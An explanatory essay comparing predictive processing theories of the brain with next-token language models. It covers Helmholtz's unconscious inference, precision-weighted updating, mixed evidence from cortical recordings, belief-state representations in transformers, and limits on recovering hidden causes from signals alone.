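# From Predicting Signals to Representing the World: Predictive Processing and the Comparison with Text Prediction

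## Predicting signals and knowing about things in the world

Predictive processing is a theory in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind which holds that the brain constantly predicts the input from its senses and learns from its errors. Its supporters make the stronger claim that by getting better at this prediction, the brain comes to know about the objects and events that produce the input, although it has no direct contact with them. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also learn by prediction. In the first stage of training, a model goes through enormous amounts of text and predicts what comes next at every point. If the theory of the brain is right, perhaps a language model can learn about the world in the same way. Judging that idea requires a few distinctions, most of which are much older than language models.

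### Signals, causes and content

When a dog barks behind a garden wall, a listener hears the dog, but only vibrations in the air reach their ear. Psychologists use the term *proximal signal* for what directly reaches the system, here the vibration at the eardrum, and *distal cause* for the thing or event further off that produced the signal, here the dog. What counts as proximal depends on where one draws the edge of the system. The proximal signal for the whole person is the sound at the ear, but for the brain alone it is the nerve impulses from the ear.

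Signals do not correspond one-to-one with their causes. A loudspeaker, or a child who is good at imitations, can produce nearly the same vibration as a barking dog. And one dog can produce a bark, a smell and a patch of brown light on the retina, which have nothing in common as signals.

Suppose the bark did come from a loudspeaker. Whether the listener has made a mistake depends on the *content* of their internal state, meaning what the state is about. The state is mistaken if it is about a dog, because there is no dog, but correct if it is only about a barking sound, because there was one. The vibration and everything that happened in the listener's head are the same on both readings. Content therefore not only labels a state but also determines when it is right or wrong.

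Philosophers have found it hard to say what gives a state one content rather than another. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two conditions on which naturalistic theories have largely converged. The state must carry information about a thing, so that the thing's presence reliably causes the state, and the system must use that information in its further processing and behaviour. Even together, these conditions do not fully determine a state's content, as the standard example of a frog shows. Flies cause a certain state in the frog's nervous system, but occasionally a bee causes it too. If the state were about whatever causes it, its content would be "fly or bee", and the frog could never be wrong.

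The usual repair is to say that a state represents what it is *supposed* to respond to, and that a history of selection determines what that is. On this view the bee triggers a false alarm, because evolution favoured the state for its role in catching flies. Learning can supply such a history as well as evolution can, so the account matters for language models. Philosophers can still dispute how far along the causal chain from the state the thing it represents lies, which they call the distality problem.

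### Perception as unconscious inference

The idea that perception must work from signals to their causes goes back at least to Ibn al-Haytham. It is usually credited to the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, whom Ibn al-Haytham preceded by more than 800 years, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. In *The Facts of Perception*, an 1878 address to the University of Berlin, Helmholtz argued that sensations are signs of external things, not images of them. An image must resemble its object in some way, as a portrait resembles its sitter, but a sign need not resemble anything as long as the same object produces the same sign under the same conditions.

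Helmholtz thought this link to the world, slight as it may seem, was enough for us to learn about regularities in the world. If the same causes produce the same signs, then regularities among the causes will show up as regularities among the signs. His example was a berry that forms both red pigment and sugar as it ripens. Neither the sensation of red nor that of sweetness resembles anything in the berry, but the two will always occur together, and a person can learn something true about berries from this.

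Wiese and Metzinger's *Vanilla PP for Philosophers* quotes an 1867 passage in which Helmholtz described the mental activity that leads from an effect on the senses to an idea of its cause. He wrote that this activity is mostly unconscious, but that its result is like that of an inference. He explained the comparison in the later address. A long series of past impressions, most of them forgotten, leaves behind a rule. That rule and the new impression are the premises, and the perceived object is the conclusion. For the bark, the rule would be that sounds of this kind have come from dogs.

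One of Helmholtz's examples shows how much the conclusion can add to the signal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* reproduces it from an 1868 text. Someone touches a table with two fingers, feels a grain of sand under each, and concludes that there are two grains. When the same person presses the two fingers together with a single grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but the person now concludes that there is one grain because they know how their fingers are positioned.

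Predictive processing keeps this picture and adds a mechanism. On Wiese and Metzinger's account, the brain holds estimates of what is currently out there, arranged in levels, with some tracking small, fleeting features and others larger, more lasting ones. From these estimates it predicts its sensory input. The mismatch between the prediction and the actual input is the *prediction error*, and the brain revises its estimates to reduce it. The predictions rest on a *generative model*, an internal model of how hidden causes produce signals, and over longer periods the errors reshape this model too. A separate argument is needed to show why this process should lead the brain to represent dogs, and not just the regularities of barking.

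The theory also covers action. In *A nice surprise?*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2017), one of the theory's best-known advocates, gives the example of someone who predicts seeing a cat but doesn't see one. The person can remove the error by changing the prediction ("I am seeing the computer screen") or by turning towards the cat, which is sitting on the desk, so that the prediction comes true. The extension of the theory that treats movement in this way is called *active inference*.

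All of this remains unsettled. Wiese and Metzinger list twelve features of predictive processing, but treat only the first seven as necessary for their collection's use of the term. They concede that the field has a cluster of related ideas and no strict definition. They also stress that the theory describes a computation, and that proposals about how neurons might carry it out are separate.

### What a text predictor is

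Here, a *text predictor* is a language model trained only to predict the next token of written text. *Tokens* are whole words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Barking", for example, might be split into "bark" and "ing". The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight. Given a sequence of tokens, the model calculates the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, written P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). For "To be or not to", an example from Millière and Buckner, a good model assigns most of the probability to "be". To generate text, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

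Training needs a measure of how badly the model did, and this measure is the *loss*. For a single prediction the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came:

loss = −ln p

If the training text continues "The dog began to" with the token "bark", and the model gave "bark" a probability of 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.05, the loss is −ln 0.05, or about 3.00. A tenfold drop in probability always adds about 2.30 to the loss. The loss is zero at a probability of 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

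After each batch of predictions, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeated over trillions of words, these shifts turn a network with random weights into one that predicts text well, and everything the network learns comes from them.

Because the loss is logarithmic, a model minimizes its average loss by matching the actual frequencies in its training text. Suppose that "The dog began to" continues there with "bark" eight times out of ten and with "whine" the other two. A model that gives "bark" a probability of 0.8 and "whine" 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.50. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 does slightly better in the eight cases but far worse in the other two, so its average loss is about 0.93. Training therefore pushes the model towards the true probabilities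 of the next token in its training text, given the tokens that came before.

Information theorists call the same quantity *surprisal*, and writers on predictive processing use the word too. Clark uses it to distinguish the technical notion from the feeling of surprise, which a system could lack altogether.

A language model's training loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If the training text contains the sentence "Dogs have six legs", giving "six" a high probability lowers the loss at that point, just as giving "four" a high probability would in a true sentence.

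### From sensations to sentences

In *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), Clark used next-word prediction to explain how brains might learn. Knowing grammar helps a learner predict the next word of a sentence, but a learner can also pick up a good deal of grammar by repeatedly trying to predict the next word and adjusting after each attempt. The learner needs no grammar lessons, because each new word shows whether the prediction was right. In a 2017 paper, Clark cautioned that his evidence came from networks that learned simplified languages, so it did not show that a learner could acquire the whole grammar of a natural language this way. The evidence has since grown much stronger, at least for grammar. Millière and Buckner report that the predictions of modern language models respond to abstract sentence structure, including agreement between words that are far apart.

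Clark's illustration, however, moves quickly from grammar to "world-knowledge". Grammar is a pattern in the text, so a system that predicts text can find it without looking beyond the text. Knowledge of dogs is about something outside the text. It would help with prediction, since a story in which a dog hears the postman continues differently from one in which the dog is asleep. But a detailed enough knowledge of which words follow which might help just as much.

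If predicting sensations is enough for a brain to learn about dogs, is predicting sentences about dogs enough too? Someone who accepts that prediction explains the brain's knowledge of dogs has to either extend the explanation to text or find a relevant difference between the two cases. For someone who doubts that explanation, the comparison doesn't support either answer.

A language model's training objective does not settle whether the model knows about things in the world. If a model knew nothing about the world because it "only predicts tokens", then on the theory under discussion a brain would know nothing about it either, since a brain in some sense only predicts nerve signals. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy, because it confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does. Rejecting the inference does not show that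 the model knows about dogs.

Three differences between brains and text predictors look as if they could matter:

- **Action.** A brain moves a body and can find out what changes as a result, whereas the training text of a text predictor would have been the same whatever the model predicted.
- **Writers.** Light and sound arrive unsorted, whereas the people who wrote the text had already picked out dogs, given them a name and put into words what makes them bark.
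- **Senses.** A listener can look over the wall and compare the bark with the sight of the dog, whereas a text predictor has a single stream of tokens and nothing to compare it with.

They need not all count against the text predictor. Text in which someone has already done the sorting might be easier to learn from than raw sound.

Helmholtz compared learning to perceive with learning one's native language. A child learns what words mean from examples of their use and later cannot remember which examples they were. The comparison is encouraging for anyone who hopes that prediction over text could do what perception does. But a child usually hears the word "dog" when dogs, or at least pictures of dogs, are present, while a text predictor has only the word and the text around it.

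### Text predictors and the systems in use in 2026

The systems people use in 2026 are trained to do more than predict text. Training on next-token prediction, or *pretraining*, produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. According to Millière and Buckner, developers then train the base model on selected examples of good responses, and after that on people's rankings of its answers, to favour answers that are helpful, honest and harmless. In another round of training, the most advanced models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers also train these systems on images, and connect them to tools and databases so that they can pursue a goal over many steps.

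Each addition relates to one of the differences above. Tools give a system something like action, and images give it a second kind of signal. Feedback from people changes what the training selects for, and on theories that tie content to function, this could change what the internal states are about. So a finished chatbot provides little evidence about text prediction alone. If it answers questions about dogs sensibly, this could be due to the text, the images or the people who ranked its answers.

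Pure text predictors still deserve attention for two reasons. They exist, since any base model trained only on text is one, and many chatbots began this way, although some developers also include images in the first stage of training. They are also the cleanest test case for the argument from predictive processing, because whatever such a model turns out to know about dogs must have come from predicting text.

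## How a brain that predicts its senses could learn about hidden causes

An outside observer can watch a fly pass in front of a frog and note which of the frog's nerve cells fire. The frog's brain receives only changes in its own sensory receptors, whether a fly or a bee caused them. Clark calls reasoning under this restriction taking the animal's perspective, by which he doesn't mean imagining how things look to a frog. His example is Fitzhugh, a researcher who in 1958 tried to work out what had stimulated an animal from the activity of its nerve fibres alone. Fitzhugh used his own knowledge of the stimulus only afterwards, to check his answers, but a brain has to do the same task without that check.

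If the brain predicts what its receptors will do next, it can learn from its nerve signals alone, without a teacher, because the receptors' activity a moment later gives the right answer. By contrast, when engineers train a network to name the animals in photographs, people have usually labelled the photographs beforehand, and the training program compares the network's answers with the labels. A frog's nerve signals come without labels. In Clark's example of learning grammar by predicting the next word, the word that actually comes next gives the right answer in the same way.

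Clark argues that a brain can learn to predict its senses before the animal perceives anything in the full sense. Receptors already turn light and sound into nerve signals, and the brain can start with bad predictions and correct them against these signals until they are good enough to support perception. This is his reply to the objection that the account may look circular, because prediction takes knowledge and an animal presumably has to perceive the world before it can know anything about it.

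### Why finding the cause helps with prediction

What a brain can learn this way depends on how its signals arise. The usual way to write this is:

s = g(c) + noise

Here *s* is the signal, *c* is the hidden causes, and *g* is the process that turns causes into signals. For a bark behind a wall, *c* might include the dog's size and its distance from the listener. The process *g* includes how a dog of that size sounds and how sound fades as it travels over the wall, and the noise is everything else that affects the signal, such as wind. The listener's brain receives *s* but not *c* or *g*.

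Suppose the dog now walks towards the wall. The barking gets louder and the listener begins to hear paws on gravel. A brain that stored only sequences of sounds would have to learn this sequence separately for large and small dogs, and for slow and fast ones. A brain that estimates the distance can predict the whole sequence from how that distance shrinks, as long as it has a reasonable estimate of *g*. It can also predict the sounds for combinations of size and speed it has never heard before. Better estimates of *c* and *g* therefore tend to produce smaller errors, and a brain that learns from its errors will tend to improve those estimates.

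Clark illustrates the idea with a drawing program that the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought up in the 1980s, after a colleague complained that students were copying diagrams of rock layers without understanding them. The program had knobs instead of a pen, and each knob controlled a geological process, such as depositing sediment, eroding it or pushing lava through it. To reproduce a diagram, a student had to work out which processes could have produced it, in which order and at what strength. In the terms above, the diagram is *s*, the knob settings are *c* and the program is *g*. A student who can do this reliably has learned some geology, although the only task was to match a picture. Clark then imagines a version of the program that has to discover the knobs for itself, as a brain would.

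The illustration also shows where the argument is weakest. Dennett's students had to think about causes because the program gave them no way to copy the diagram. It is less clear what would stop a brain from storing patterns in its signals without estimating what produced them. Clark describes learning about the world as "a good way" to predict the senses, which leaves room for other ways. A student might also reproduce the diagram with a sequence of events that never happened to the real rocks, which raises the question of when signals are enough to identify their true causes.

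### Precision and the size of a correction

A prediction error should change the brain's estimate more when the signal is more reliable. In this theory, the measure of reliability is *precision*, which is one divided by the variance, so measurements that scatter widely have low precision.

Suppose a listener expects the dog to be 10 metres away, with a precision of 1, and the sound suggests 16 metres, with a precision of 2. To keep the example simple, the signal is already in metres. The update then goes as follows:

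error = 16 − 10 = 6

weight on the error = 2 / (1 + 2) = 2/3

new estimate = 10 + (2/3 × 6) = 14

The new estimate lies closer to the sound than to the expectation because the sound was more precise. If wind lowered the sound's precision to 0.5, the weight would fall to 1/3 and the new estimate would be 12.

Another way to reach 14 is closer to what a network of simple units could do. It scores each candidate estimate by multiplying its squared distance from each source by that source's precision, then adding the two results. An estimate of 10 gives (1 × 0) + (2 × 36) = 72, and an estimate of 16 gives (1 × 36) + (2 × 0) = 36. An estimate of 14 gives (1 × 16) + (2 × 4) = 24, the lowest possible total. A system can therefore find the best estimate by adjusting its current one a little at a time in whichever direction lowers the total.

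Brains would also have to estimate precision, because it changes with the situation. Clark gives the example of driving in fog, where a driver should rely more on knowledge of the road and less on their eyes, except where the fog clears. He identifies attention with weighting errors by their estimated precision. This weighting can go wrong. In an experiment he describes, students were told that a faint recording of "White Christmas" might start during the noise they were about to hear. Almost a third reported hearing the song start, although it was never played.

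If the uncertainties follow bell curves, 14 is also the exact answer under Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence. Real scenes are harder because they have many causes. Thirty causes that can each be present or absent make more than a billion combinations, and an exact calculation would have to consider all of them. *Approximate Bayesian inference* instead uses a simpler set of beliefs and adjusts them to be as close to the exact answer as possible. It does this by lowering *free energy*, which is the surprisal of the signal under the generative model plus a penalty for the gap between the simpler beliefs and the exact ones. Adjusting the beliefs shrinks the penalty, and adjusting the model can also make the signals less surprising. In this theory, perception is the quick adjustment of beliefs and learning is the slow adjustment of the model. With bell curves,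 finding the best estimate by lowering free energy means lowering the weighted total from the example.

Prior beliefs help the brain get from signals to objects, as *binocular rivalry* illustrates. When experimenters show a face to one eye and a house to the other, people don't see a stable blend. They see the face for a while, then the house, then the face again. A blend would account for both eyes' signals at once, so a system that only fitted its current input should settle on it. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy, another prominent defender of the theory, argued with colleagues in 2008 that the brain rejects the blend because a face and a house almost never occupy the same place at the same time. On their account, seeing either object leaves the other eye's signal unexplained, and the resulting error forces a switch. If they are right, the brain is choosing between possible objects and not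 just between patterns of light. Clark accepts the account but thinks it incomplete, because attention and eye movements probably contribute too.

### From pixels to objects in stages

According to the theory, the brain gets from points of light to an animal through levels of estimates. Each level predicts the activity of the level below and treats that activity as its sensory input. Neighbouring points in an image usually have similar brightness, and the places where they differ often lie along a line, so a level that estimates an edge can predict many points at once. The next level can learn which edges occur together, for example as stripes, and a higher level can learn which stripes and shapes belong to a zebra.

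Some predictions in the nervous system do not involve causes in this sense. In a 2005 experiment that Clark describes, Hosoya and colleagues recorded from the output cells of the retina in salamanders and rabbits. These cells signal how much one spot differs from what its surroundings would predict. When the researchers changed the animals' visual environment, about half of the cells adjusted within seconds to the statistics of the new scene. The retina was adapting its predictions, but it based them only on the similarity of nearby points. The argument works only if the higher levels do something that the retina does not.

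Three artificial networks made it plausible that a brain could learn about hidden causes by predicting its senses. In 1995 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published the *wake-sleep algorithm*, a way to train a network known as a Helmholtz machine. To recognize causes, a network needs a model of how causes produce signals, but to learn that model it seems to need examples of recognized causes. To get around this, their network had recognition connections running up from the image and generative connections running down. In the wake phase, a real image activates hidden units through the recognition connections, and training adjusts the generative connections to better reproduce each layer from the layer above. In the sleep phase, the network generates an image from the top down. The hidden activity that produced this image is known, so training can adjust the recognition connections to recover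 it.

Hinton's group first tried this on images of four by four pixels. A simple two-stage process made each image by choosing between vertical and horizontal, then choosing which bars of that orientation to include. After two million random examples, the network had learned this process and generated images with almost exactly the right probabilities. To encourage a solution that people could interpret, the researchers had allowed only positive generative connections to the pixels. Without that constraint, the algorithm still found the right probabilities, but in a much more complicated way that needed more hidden units. So even in this toy case, a network could match the signals without learning the simple causes that had produced them.

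The same group trained ten networks on handwritten digits, one for each digit, with 700 examples each. They classified a new digit by finding which network gave it the shortest description. The error rate was 4.8 per cent, compared with 5.6 per cent for the best standard network trained on labels. The networks did not discover the ten categories themselves, because people had already sorted the training images by digit.

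*A fast learning algorithm for deep belief nets* presents Hinton's later digit network, which had three hidden layers and learned a generative model of digit images together with their labels. Its feature detectors learned from images without labels, and a version of wake-sleep then fine-tuned the whole network. Clark reports that the network, trained on 60,000 images and tested on 10,000, beat all the standard label-trained networks except those specially designed for the task. So learning to produce digits was a good way to learn to recognize them. Clark also points out that Hinton's networks differ in important ways from the predictive processing models he defends.

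Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard came closer to those models in 1999. They trained a network only to predict thousands of small patches from five photographs of natural scenes. Three modules at the first level each received a patch of 16 by 16 pixels, and one module at the second level predicted the activity of all three. The second level sent its predictions down to the first, which sent only the errors back up. After training, the first-level units responded to edges and bars at particular angles, much as some cells in the visual cortex do, and the second-level units responded to combinations of these.

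The network also reproduced a puzzling effect in the visual cortex, where some cells respond strongly to a short line but weakly, or not at all, when the same line extends beyond the area they monitor. Of the 32 first-level error units that Rao and Ballard examined, 28 behaved like this. Lines in natural scenes usually continue, so the second level had learned to predict long ones, and a short line caused much more error than a long one. When the researchers cut the connections from the second level, the effect disappeared in 23 of the 28 units. This was good evidence that a predictive network could explain the cells' behavior, but it did not rule out other explanations. Rao and Ballard noted that connections within a single visual area might play a part.

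Rao and Ballard showed that a network could learn to represent edges and groups of edges by predicting pixels. It did not learn to represent objects. An edge in an image often marks the boundary of a thing, but it can also come from a shadow or a stripe on a flat surface. The idea that prediction could also teach a system to represent zebras and dogs was an extrapolation from this result.

### The evidence from the cortex

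*Predictive coding*, in the sense that neuroscientists usually test, is the proposal that higher areas of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, send predictions down to lower areas. Circuits there would subtract the predictions from the incoming activity, and particular cells would send the remaining error back up. The evidence could favour some of these claims and not others. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026) sorts thirty-six concepts into three hypotheses, two of which are that predictions suppress activity and that errors travel upwards.

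Brain imaging supplied much of the early support. Clark gives weight to a 2010 study by Tobias Egner and colleagues, who showed people pictures of faces and houses. Before each picture, a coloured frame indicated whether the chance of a face was 25, 50 or 75 per cent. In a brain area that responds to faces, activity differed most between faces and houses when a face was unlikely. When people strongly expected a face, the area responded equally to both. A simple face detector would not behave like that, but an area that combined the expectation of a face with surprise at seeing one might. The Simons Foundation (2021) reported that O'Connell, an initially sceptical researcher, had reviewed the evidence with Clark and found that many of the older studies supported the theory only weakly, but that newer methods had produced stronger support.

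Later recordings from individual nerve cells are less favourable. *Predictive coding* (Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos, 2025) reviews experiments designed to separate surprise from *adaptation*, the tendency of nerve cells to respond less when a stimulus repeats. If an animal hears the tones A, A, A, B, a strong response to B may only mean that the cells that respond to B have not adapted. So experimenters play AAAB many times and then play AAAA, where the last tone is a repetition but breaks the pattern. A cell that signals prediction errors should respond to that tone, while an adapted cell should not.

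Brain imaging and recordings of electrical fields showed responses to these violations in many areas, including sensory ones. But when researchers recorded *spikes*, the impulses nerve cells send to other cells, they found no such responses in the early and middle stages of hearing and vision. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, only about 2 per cent of cells responded in one study and 9 per cent in another. Gabhart and colleagues attribute the conflict to the methods. Imaging and field recordings largely reflect the input an area receives, including feedback from higher areas, while spikes are its output. Responses to a simple change of tone, by contrast, appeared throughout the cortex and persisted under an anaesthetic that largely shut down the prefrontal areas, so they don't seem to depend on predictions from higher areas.

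The monkeys in the key experiments had no task, so a defender of predictive coding could say that their brains gave the errors low precision. Gabhart and colleagues answer that prefrontal cells had picked up the pattern anyway, and that attention changes responses in early visual areas by only about 5 to 23 per cent. They prefer a theory they call predictive routing. In this theory, higher areas use slow brain rhythms to dampen the sensory pathways for what they expect, and an unexpected input produces a stronger response because its pathways have not been dampened. The brain still predicts, but it has no dedicated error cells.

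Other recent work also points away from the classical circuit. *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* reports recordings from monkeys and mice in which only higher areas responded to violations of the pattern. Directly manipulating inhibitory cells also gave no evidence of subtraction. In *Hierarchical interactions between sensory cortices defy predictive coding*, Westerberg and Roelfsema (2025) compared predictive coding with known patterns of activity during perception and shifts of attention, and concluded that a rival family of theories fits those patterns better.

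Some of the evidence is positive. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* reports cells that respond when an expected sound fails to arrive. This is a useful test because there is no new sound at that moment to confuse with the error. *Evidence for predictive computations in a brain hierarchy during a visual search* supports a mixture, in which the deep layers of the cortex exchange messages roughly as predictive coding proposes while another mechanism handles suppression. That result comes from field recordings, however, so Gabhart and colleagues' doubts about such data apply to it. Rao has also moved on from the 1999 model, proposing in *A sensory–motor theory of the neocortex* (2024) that every area of the cortex estimates actions as well as sensory states.

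### How much depends on the neuroscience

Clark separates the broad idea that the brain is a many-levelled prediction engine from the specific proposal about how it works, and accepts that the broad idea could be right even if many details of the proposal are wrong. The argument from signals to hidden causes belongs to the broad idea, because it depends on what a system can learn by predicting, whether the brain carries errors in special cells, in rhythms or in some other way. Hinton's wake-sleep network learned the recipe for the bars without passing prediction errors up through its levels. The absence of error signals in early sensory cortex therefore doesn't refute the argument.

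The claim that people actually learned about dogs by predicting their senses requires the brain to compare predictions with sensory input and change as a result. If the early visual areas mostly respond to current input and adapt to repetition, their sensitivity to edges may owe more to evolution or to other kinds of learning. The oddball experiments also test how the brain responds to patterns it has just learned, not how a child learns over years to recognize dogs. A brain might react strongly to surprises without having learned its categories from them. It could also learn slowly from errors too faint for these methods to detect.

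A text predictor certainly learns from prediction errors, because engineers wrote its training procedure. The brain could provide a precedent, a system that has come to know about the world by predicting its signals, but neuroscientists disagree about whether it is one. Until they agree, the argument that a text predictor could do the same depends mostly on the claim that predicting signals well leads a system to learn about their causes. Mathematicians can study that claim without settling how the cortex works.

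## When prediction recovers the hidden causes and when it cannot

Hinton's network for images of bars reached the right probabilities in two ways, only one of which matched the process that generated the images. Mathematicians have explained why this happens in general. A system that predicts a signal perfectly has to keep track of everything in the past that affects the odds of what comes next. But quite different causes can produce exactly the same signal, and predicting that signal can't distinguish between them.

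### What a perfect predictor has to remember

Two pasts are interchangeable for a predictor if each possible future has the same probability after either one. For a fair die, all pasts are interchangeable, but predicting a traffic light requires knowing which colour came last and for how long. In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield call a complete set of interchangeable pasts a *causal state*. They prove that the current causal state is as useful for prediction as the entire past, and that no equally good summary takes less memory. Statisticians call a summary that keeps everything relevant a *sufficient statistic*.

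The name "causal states" is a little misleading. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they mean causation only in the weakest sense, David Hume's, in which one kind of event causes another if the second always follows the first, and they loosen even this to allow for probabilities. By that standard, a falling barometer could count as a cause of storms.

In a *hidden Markov model*, the signal comes from a process that moves between hidden states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. The process emits a symbol with each move, and an observer sees only these symbols. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple example that cycles through three states, emitting a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. The states here are called Zero, One and Random, after what the process will emit next.

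An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each state a probability of 1/3. The table shows how these probabilities change if the observer then sees a 1.

| State before the digit | Probability | Chance of emitting 1 | Product | State after the digit | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | One | 0 |
| One | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | Random | 2/3 |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | Zero | 1/3 |

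The products add up to 1/2, so the observer divides each by 1/2 to make the new probabilities add up to 1. In general, if η is the list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the chance of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state, then:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

This list is the observer's *belief state*. It is a sufficient statistic, because nothing else about the past would improve the forecast.

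A perfect predictor must keep track of more than its forecast for the next digit. After 0 and then 1, it can be sure that the process is in Random. After 1 and then 0, Zero and One are equally likely. In both cases the next digit has an even chance of being 0 or 1, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and has only a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the second. A system that kept only its forecast for the next digit would treat the two pasts alike, so it could not give the right probabilities for the following digit in both cases.

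This argument applies directly to systems that carry a running summary from one step to the next. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, can use all the earlier tokens for each prediction, so it might not need a summary. Shai and colleagues say the consequences for transformers are much less obvious, and treat them as something to test.

### Belief states inside networks

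They trained a small transformer on sequences from another process with three hidden states. This process has infinitely many possible belief states, which form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle. The network received only the tokens. As it reads, its units compute numbers called *activations*. Using linear regression, the researchers looked for the two-dimensional slice of the 64-dimensional activations that best matched the correct belief states, and this slice reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which belief state went with which sequence, the same procedure found no structure, so the regression hadn't imposed the pattern.

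Their other process emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. Distances between the network's activations closely followed distances between the belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but followed distances between the next-token forecasts much less well (R² of 0.31). The activations had preserved distinctions that matter only for predicting later tokens. The match with the belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the network's layers.

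These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The researchers also had not tested whether the network used its belief states. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further on both points in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available language models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them designed for the study. The peak R² for recovering the belief states from the activations ranged from 0.83 to 0.99.

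They then edited the activations to replace one belief state with another. The models' predictions shifted towards those that fit the new belief state, which didn't happen when the inserted state was random. This is good evidence that the models used the information. But a belief state includes the forecast for the next token, and Balcells and colleagues accept that this part alone could have produced the effect. They had also chosen processes that the models could predict well. Even then, the main model's forecasts were typically only about as accurate as those of a predictor that uses the last three to five tokens.

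### Different causes, same signal

A network can represent belief states over a process that never existed. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can produce, but that a quantum model can produce with a single quantum bit of memory. The networks' activations matched the belief states of the quantum model far better than those of a conventional approximation. Yet an ordinary computer can generate the same sequences. The networks had learned a compact way to predict the sequences, not how they were made.

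Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same sequences. For example, repeatedly tossing one fair coin gives results that nobody can tell apart from those of alternating between two fair coins. The researchers expect a transformer to learn belief states over the smallest model that fits, which here has one coin, even if there were really two.

Statisticians call a hidden structure *identifiable* if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. They usually ignore differences that don't matter, such as which hidden state is number one and which is number two. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) shows that for hidden Markov models and others, this labelling is often the only thing the data leave undetermined. Other ambiguities are more serious, and they can arise with only two causes.

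Suppose two instruments give readings x₁ and x₂, which could arise in either of two worlds:

World A: x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂

World B: x₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and x₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

The causes z₁ and z₂ are independent of each other, and so are u₁ and u₂. All four follow the standard bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. In World A each cause affects one reading, and in World B each affects both. The readings in World B have these properties:

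variance of x₁ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

variance of x₂ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1

covariance of x₁ and x₂ = (1 − 1)/2 = 0

Sums and differences of independent bell-curve variables also follow bell curves, and here a covariance of zero means that the readings are independent. So x₁ and x₂ are independent standard bell-curve variables in both worlds, and we could not distinguish the worlds from any number of readings. For example, the readings 1.2 and 0.4 are equally probable in both worlds. They would come from z₁ = 1.2 and z₂ = 0.4 in World A, and from u₁ ≈ 1.13 and u₂ ≈ 0.57 in World B. Someone who could change a single cause directly would notice the difference, because changing u₁ moves both readings.

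The causes in World B lie along axes at 45 degrees to those in World A. The readings form a round cloud, which has no preferred axes. If the causes were instead equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, the readings would fill a square in World A and a diamond in World B, so an observer could tell the worlds apart. More generally, Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the readings are weighted sums of independent causes that don't follow bell curves, an observer can recover the causes, apart from their order and scale.

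That result no longer helps when causes can combine in more complicated ways, as light, surfaces and viewing angles do in a photograph. In the square example, we can stretch each cause until it follows a bell curve, rotate the resulting round cloud, then reverse the stretching. This gives a new pair of independent causes that fill the square just as evenly, but each depends on both of the old ones. A model can start from the new pair, reverse these steps to recover the old pair, and continue as before, producing exactly the same data as the original model.

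In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that any set of two or more independent, continuously varying causes has infinitely many alternatives that would produce the same data. In each alternative, every cause depends on all the original ones. Without further assumptions, a learner that sees only the data cannot know which set is real. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published similar results in 1999.

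To check whether this mattered in practice, the same researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, on seven sets of images for which they knew the true factors, such as the position of a shape. The methods were meant to represent each factor in its own internal variable. How well a model did this depended more on its random starting point and training settings than on the method. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick out the good models without using the true factors.

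### Assumptions that narrow the choice

These theorems allow for any kind of world, and the hidden causes may be easier to recover in the actual one. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello's group accepts that structure in real data may lead a model to the right solution. Much of the work surveyed in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) looks for assumptions that make the solution unique.

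One approach uses something else the learner can observe, such as the time. Suppose that at noon the variance of one cause, z₁ or u₁, rises from 1 to 4. In World A, x₁ now has a variance of 4, x₂ still has a variance of 1, and their covariance is still 0. In World B, both readings have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The learner can now distinguish the worlds, which it couldn't do from the morning's data. It still has to assume that the causes remain independent and that they produce the readings in the same way all day. If u₁ and u₂ could become correlated at noon, World B could produce the same data as World A. Other researchers assume that causes fall into clusters, or that each cause influences only a few things.

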